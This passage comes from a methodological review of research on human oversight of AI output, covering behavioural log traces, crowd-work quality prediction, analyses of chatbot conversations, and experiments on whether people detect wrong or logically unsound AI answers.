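This can make a weak pattern look certain. Suppose a cluster contains 400 windows from nine people, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the windows were independent, the average score would have a standard error of 0.2/√400, or 0.01, and a difference of 0.05 from everyone else would be very strong evidence. With only nine independent scores, the standard error is 0.2/√9, or about 0.07, and the same difference could easily be chance.

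Comparing training and test windows should guard against such flukes, but only if the two sets come from different people. Liu and colleagues left out one participant at a time when they validated the autoencoder, but they don't say whether they also kept each participant's windows together when they tested the clusters. If they didn't, two nearly identical windows from the same person, with the same score, could have ended up in different sets. The cluster would then pass the test even if it didn't hold for other people.

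The researchers acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model, but they suggest using the patterns to trigger help, with thresholds that depend on the situation. An interface might highlight names and numbers for checking when someone pastes repeatedly, or limit how fast a person can scroll. Highlighting does little harm if the person has already checked the text. Limiting scrolling speed is harder to justify on this evidence, since many people scroll quickly because they know which part of the text they want.

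### Predicting the quality of crowd work

Employers who buy thousands of small pieces of work from strangers online had a similar problem long before chatbots, because they cannot check every piece. In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur tried to predict the quality of such work from clicks, scrolling, typing and delays, without looking at the answers. They ran three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

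| | Finding nouns | Tagging pictures | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 185 | 114 | 63 |
| Workers | 21 | 52 | 45 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual quality | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

In the noun task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. A model used clicks, ticked boxes and timing to predict whether a submission would pass a threshold of 80% accuracy. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 63% for always predicting a pass. Clicks and ticked boxes made some failures easy to predict, since someone who ticks almost nothing is bound to miss the nouns. Rzeszotarski and Kittur noticed this and removed the clicks and boxes, and the model was still right 78% of the time.

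Another model identified cheating in the picture task with 93% accuracy, using only the time spent and the number of different characters typed. Raters had classed only 17 of the 114 submissions as cheating, so labelling every submission as not cheating would already have been 85% accurate.

These models probably detect effort better than judgment. A worker who types the same few letters and leaves is easy to spot, as were the students who answered test questions too fast to have read them. Prediction was weakest for reading comprehension, where people could work hard and still misunderstand the passage. The correlation was 0.26, so the traces account for about 7% of the variation in scores.

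Copying also had the opposite meaning in the comprehension task. Many successful workers copied their written answer from the passage, which was the right place to find it, whereas high scorers in the trip-planning task copied from a chatbot that was giving them false information. Both look the same in a log that records only the paste, so a model trained on one task could give the wrong warning in the other.

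### Prediction for people the model has not seen

Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested their models with tenfold cross-validation. They divided the submissions into ten parts, trained a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. But the 185 noun submissions came from only 21 workers, about nine each, and the researchers don't mention keeping each worker's submissions together. They may therefore have trained the model on some of a worker's submissions and tested it on others by the same worker.

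Workers were very consistent. When the researchers included each worker's identity in the model's input, the correlation in the noun task rose from 0.33 to 0.89. This helps an employer who rehires the same people, but not one who is assessing new workers.

A model can learn to recognise people from their logs even without names. Suppose that ten of 20 people overrely on a chatbot, and that their logs differ only in each person's characteristic scrolling speed, which is unrelated to overreliance. A model trained on half of each person's windows can learn which speeds belong to the people who overrely and label the remaining windows almost perfectly, but it would do no better than chance on someone new.

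A fair test puts all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. Researchers also have to choose the features and thresholds before they look at the test group, and compare the result with a simple guess. Rzeszotarski and Kittur came closer to such a test when they trained a model on the comprehension task and applied it to the noun task, where its predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.49. This suggests that some signs of effort carry over between tasks, though some workers may have done both tasks.

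A model that predicts well for new people may still not help a supervisor decide which answers to recheck. In *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues proposed models of crowd work to predict both how accurate a worker is and whether a particular label is correct. Supervising people who work with AI requires the second kind of prediction, since even a careful person accepts some errors. The windows in the chatbot experiment can't be used to make such predictions, because each has a score for the whole task rather than for the statement the person was reading at the time.

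### Real conversations with unknown errors

AI developers can study far more people than laboratories can, because users leave a written record of every conversation. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January. It used an AI model to look for 11 behaviours that the company regards as signs of skilled use. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and checked facts in 8.7%.

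Users did both less often when Claude produced a product such as a document, an app or code. They checked facts in 5.5% of those conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, even though they gave more detailed instructions. Anthropic suggests that a polished product may seem to need less checking, but adds that facts may matter less in such tasks or that people may test the code elsewhere, and the log doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

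Questioning was also more common in conversations where users refined their requests over several exchanges (17.9%) than in those where they did not (3.2%). Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and push back, but acknowledges that the relationship is only a correlation. Part of the correlation may come from length, because longer conversations give users more chances to question something.

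A bigger problem is that nobody knows which of Claude's answers were wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a serious error, and users check facts in 87 of the 1,000, about the rate in Anthropic's sample.

| | Selective checkers | Indiscriminate checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an error, checked | 60 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Conversations without an error, checked | 27 of 900 | 78 of 900 |
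| All conversations, checked | 87 of 1,000 | 87 of 1,000 |

The first group checks mostly where it matters, while the second chooses what to check no better than at random. A developer who knows only the overall rate of checking cannot tell which group its users resemble. A rise in that rate over time would also be ambiguous, since users may have become more careful or the answers may have become worse.

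Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI annotators to look for failures in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. The annotators found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures where they gave no visible sign of it. Someone who spots a mistake and closes the window leaves no sign, and in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they never replied to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share without a visible sign fell to 50%. The labelling of failures is also uncertain. Two AI annotators agreed on 94% of cases in a large sample, but both could be wrong, and the researchers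 had no set of known answers to compare them with.

In a second analysis, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to rate how skilfully users worked with the chatbot in about 27,000 conversations. The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent, partly because they attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. The researchers conclude that active engagement leads to more success.

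The link between fluency and visible failures comes partly from how the two were labelled. The AI model rated users as fluent partly because they criticised and refined the answers, and a failure counts as visible when the user gives some sign of it. Users who object will therefore tend to be rated as fluent and to have their failures counted as visible, whether or not their objections are right. The participant who asked about air on the moon would probably have received credit for questioning the chatbot's reasoning, but a conversation log would not have shown whether they submitted a wrong ranking afterwards.

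To learn whether users checked answers selectively, developers could ask experts to judge a random sample of answers without seeing how the users replied. Developers would still have to follow users after the conversation ended to find out what they did with the answers, as the laboratory researchers did by collecting the finished summaries and itineraries.

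## Judging whether an AI's argument is sound

A user can catch a wrong admission price in a chatbot's itinerary by checking the museum's website. But an argument can fail even when all its facts are correct, because the conclusion may not follow from them. People have to find that kind of mistake by reasoning, which leaves fewer traces in a log.

### True premises and a step that does not follow

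Suppose a chatbot argues that the small town's old bridge is damaged:

1. The county puts a weight limit on every bridge with a cracked main girder.
2. The old bridge has a weight limit.
3. Therefore, the old bridge has a cracked main girder.

The first two lines are the premises, and both are true. But the county also limits the weight on bridges with weak foundations, so the third line doesn't follow. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This argument is invalid and therefore unsound, even if the girder turns out to be cracked.

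One official might check both premises carefully and still miss the bad step, while another notices it at once.

| Trace | Official who checks the premises and misses the bad step | Official who notices the bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | The county's rules and a photograph of the bridge's sign | Perhaps none |
| Time spent | Several minutes | Perhaps a few seconds |
| Thinking aloud | "Yes, the rules do say that" | "Couldn't the limit be there for another reason?" |
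| Edits to the argument | None, or changes of wording | Deletes or weakens the conclusion |

The first official leaves a fuller log than the second, who may leave no trace because people don't always voice an objection or edit a text they reject.

Noticing the bad step can also help a reader decide what to look up. The second official might open the bridge's inspection report, which would settle whether the girder is cracked but not whether the chatbot's argument was good. If the girder is cracked, both officials will have a true belief, and a researcher who scored only their conclusions could not tell which of them had judged the argument well.

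Many everyday arguments aren't meant to be valid in this strict sense. If nine in ten of the county's weight limits were due to cracked girders, the chatbot's premises would make its conclusion likely but not certain. A reader would then need that figure as well as the reasoning to judge the argument.

### A wrong conclusion under correct reasoning

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge an AI's answers to 15 questions. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which many employers give to job applicants. One question presents a passage about the importance of free speech in modern democracies and asks whether the passage depends on the assumption that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. The correct answer is that it doesn't.

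Participants read GPT-5's responses to the questions and judged whether each was correct, without answering the questions themselves. Each response had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning above it unchanged.

The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The percentages below are estimates from their statistical model, and the last two columns are calculated from those estimates.

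| Length of response | Correct responses judged correct (H) | Wrong responses judged wrong (1 − F) | d′, discrimination | c, response tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% | −0.12 | −0.63 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% | 0.99 | −0.39 |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% | 0.32 | −0.66 |

Medium-length responses had the best results for both correct and wrong answers, so the people who read them were not just more suspicious. But the evidence that length made the difference is weak. There were only seven wrong responses, or a little over two per length, and each question had a single response. The same pattern could have appeared if the medium-length errors were on easier questions. The model allows for differences in difficulty, but it can't fully separate the effect of a question from the effect of length when each question appears at only one length. The estimates are also imprecise.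 For wrong responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 71% for medium length and from 17% to 49% for long ones.

The low scores on wrong responses are more striking, since random guessing would have caught half of them. Participants could have caught these errors by comparing the last line with the analysis above it, without finding a bad step in the reasoning. Some noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Others may have agreed with the analysis and skimmed the conclusion, in which case they judged most of the text correctly but still gave the wrong answer.

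Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate length from reading time. At a normal pace, the shortest response takes about ten seconds to read and the longest nearly 40. They therefore cannot say whether the amount of text, the time spent reading it or something else, such as tiredness, affected people's judgment. They did not log reading time, though they recommend doing so in future. The only trace they collected was a short written reason for each judgment, and they have not yet tested whether better reasons went with better judgments.

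### Leaving the last step to the reader

An AI can also leave part of the reasoning to the reader. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. They compared an AI that explained its verdict, an AI that turned the relevant information into a question, and no feedback. In the bridge case, the explaining AI might point out that bridges can have weight limits for other reasons, while the questioning AI might ask whether every bridge with a weight limit has a cracked girder.

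People recognised logically flawed statements significantly better when they received questions than when they received explanations or no feedback, even though the explanations came from a system that was always right. This is encouraging because people who received questions had to draw the conclusion themselves. However, they might also have caught more flawed statements because the questions made them more suspicious of every statement.

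A useful question also has to address the right gap in the argument, so the system must already have found that gap. This limits what the method can do about an AI's own mistakes. A chatbot that has just made the faulty argument about the girder is unlikely to then ask the question that would expose the fault.

MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a page about the same project, adds that the questions increased people's desire to verify information with additional sources. People can want to verify information without doing so, and more sources wouldn't reveal a purely logical flaw. Those who wanted them may have stopped taking the statement for granted, or they may have been looking for the problem in the wrong place. The page reports the increase for the group as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the people who wanted more sources were the ones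 who recognised the flaws.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar idea and measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. The 397 participants in their analysis each answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question has five options and requires no specialist knowledge. Participants answered alone, read advice written by GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice was right about half the time.

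The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the advice. One group saw the advice alone, and another also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain of. The last group read an argument for an unnamed answer and had to work out which option it supported.

The rates below cover only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. F, d′ and c are calculated from the rates in the paper.

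| | Right advice followed (H) | Wrong advice followed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer left unnamed | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting and unnamed answers significantly reduced overreliance. People who saw them also followed less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' overall measure, H divided by F.

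That measure can improve without any gain in discrimination. The reviewer who became stricter after the employer introduced a checklist would have raised it from 1.5 to 1.95 with no change in d′. The disclaimer group followed slightly more of the right advice, so greater strictness can't explain its whole result. But neither of the group's two rates differed clearly from those of people who saw only the advice, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the overall measure in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar.

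A disclaimer helped, which is also surprising because similar notices had little effect on whether people checked a chatbot's facts. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, and participants could not ask the chatbot anything, so they could check its advice only by rereading the question and thinking about it. That is the right kind of check for a logic problem, but a log of page openings would not record it.

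The experiment measured how long people spent on the advice relative to how long they had spent on their first answer. They spent longest when the advice didn't name an answer, and longer with highlighting than with plain advice. The disclaimer group had the best results but took about as long as the group that saw plain advice. Bo and colleagues conclude that more time doesn't necessarily go with better reliance. But they compared different designs, some of which took longer to decipher. Among people who saw the same design, those who took longer might still have been better at rejecting wrong advice.

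Participants answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly alone and 46.1% after the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever they or the AI had it.

### Consulting a chatbot and following it

Everyone in that experiment saw the advice, but in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to open a chatbot and recorded the choice. Participants answered seven trick questions adapted from the cognitive reflection test. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, based on GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

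In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. The second group opened the chatbot on 54.4% of the questions where it was set to be right and 52.8% of those where it was set to be wrong. These rates were unlikely to differ much because people had to open the chat before they could see its answer.

Once people had opened the chat, they followed 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.62 and a response bias (c) of −1.14, so people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but were strongly inclined to accept both.

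People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, and these figures include questions on which they never opened it. In the second experiment, with 485 people, opening the chat was associated with about three times the odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was right and about a quarter of the odds when it was wrong. Opening the chat was therefore a good or bad sign depending on the quality of the AI, and the log alone was not enough to tell which.

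Shaw and Nave call their explanation "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, they classify as surrender 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong. But they infer this from the final answer, not from any record of scrutiny. Someone who worked through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing is counted the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale. The person who objected that the moon has no air would also count as having surrendered if the chatbot then persuaded them.

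People followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers, but many would have made the same mistake without help. The wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points over all questions. If it lowered accuracy only where people opened the chat, the drop there was about 27 points, which is large but much smaller than 79.8%.

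The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people could become more discriminating. Half received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right.

| When people opened the chat | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (H) | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed (F) | 80.0% | 57.7% |
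| d′, discrimination | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c, response tendency | −1.00 | −0.81 |

Payment and feedback made people reject far more wrong answers without following fewer right ones. These rates cover only questions on which people chose to open the chat, and payment and feedback may also have changed who opened it and when. Accuracy on all questions with a chatbot, whether or not people opened the chat, avoids this problem. It rose from 68.5% to 81.0% when the chatbot was right and from 30.7% to 45.5% when it was wrong.

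The most likely reason is that people solved more of the problems themselves. On the one question each person had to answer without the chatbot, payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. Someone who has worked out the answer can reject a different one from the chatbot without finding the fault in its rationale. This is good judgment, but it happens in the person's head, and the extra time taken may be the only trace of it in the log.

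The experiments provide little evidence about whether the time people take is a trace of independent judgment. A 30-second limit in the second experiment made people less accurate with and without the chatbot, but it had no clear effect on how selectively they followed its advice. Shaw and Nave list response times among their outcomes, but their main results relate accuracy to whether people opened the chat, not to how long they spent on the chatbot's answer.

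### How sure people are

If a log can't show which arguments people judged well, their self-assessments may not show it either. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 LSAT problems with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises this experiment and a second one with 452 people, reports that the first group scored about three points above a normative baseline but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern was much weaker or absent with AI. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* also describes the overestimation as general.

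A person can overestimate their total score and still know which answers to doubt. Suppose someone gets 12 of 20 problems right and feels 95% sure of each of those, but only 55% sure of each of the eight they got wrong. They would expect a score of 15.8, nearly four points too high, even though they were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

Estimated and actual totals therefore don't measure discrimination. They also aren't process traces, so they can't show whether people who sent the AI more prompts or questioned its replies were better at recognising its mistakes.

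Confidence ratings for individual answers are more useful, and Shaw and Nave collected them in their third experiment. People were more confident when the chatbot was available (82.2% on average, compared with 77.5% without it), and about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, an extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 55% chance.

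Bo and colleagues' LSAT results are less reassuring, because across the four groups, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the AI's advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, since when its members followed the AI, their confidence rose less if the advice was wrong. A supervisor who rechecked only the answers people felt unsure about would probably miss many mistakes, at least on problems like these.

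### The same argument with one word moved

None of these experiments relates process traces to people's judgments of matched sound and unsound arguments. Bo and colleagues came closest, because they prepared right and wrong advice for each question and timed how long people spent on it. But the two versions argued for different answers, so people could judge them by the answer alone. The researchers also compared the times between designs instead of between good and bad decisions. The first study in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) used six questions to test how well people distinguish between causal claims, but the interaction traces came from the second study, which connected them with interviews.

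A better pair of arguments would have the same topic, length and conclusion. The bridge argument becomes valid if its first line says that the county puts a weight limit *only* on bridges with a cracked main girder, instead of on *every* bridge with one. Experimenters could show each participant one version from each of many such pairs, so that everyone sees both valid and invalid arguments. They could tell participants to take the premises as true, and record how long they spent on each line and what they said.

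People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. Both versions here have the same conclusion, so belief bias should raise acceptance of both and show up mainly in c. Rereading the first line might predict better discrimination between the versions, or people might reread it equally often whether or not they understood the difference.

None of these experiments used philosophical arguments, which would be a harder test. One such argument is that every law has a lawmaker and nature has laws, so nature has a lawmaker. The first premise is plausible if "law" means something a parliament passes, and the second if it means a regularity that physicists describe. A reader who looked up each premise separately could find good support for both and still miss that the word had changed its meaning.

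Experimenters could plant mistakes of this kind because they can say exactly where the reasoning fails. A valid argument that rests on a premise philosophers dispute would be harder to use, because two careful readers could reach opposite verdicts and there would be no agreed answer to score them against.
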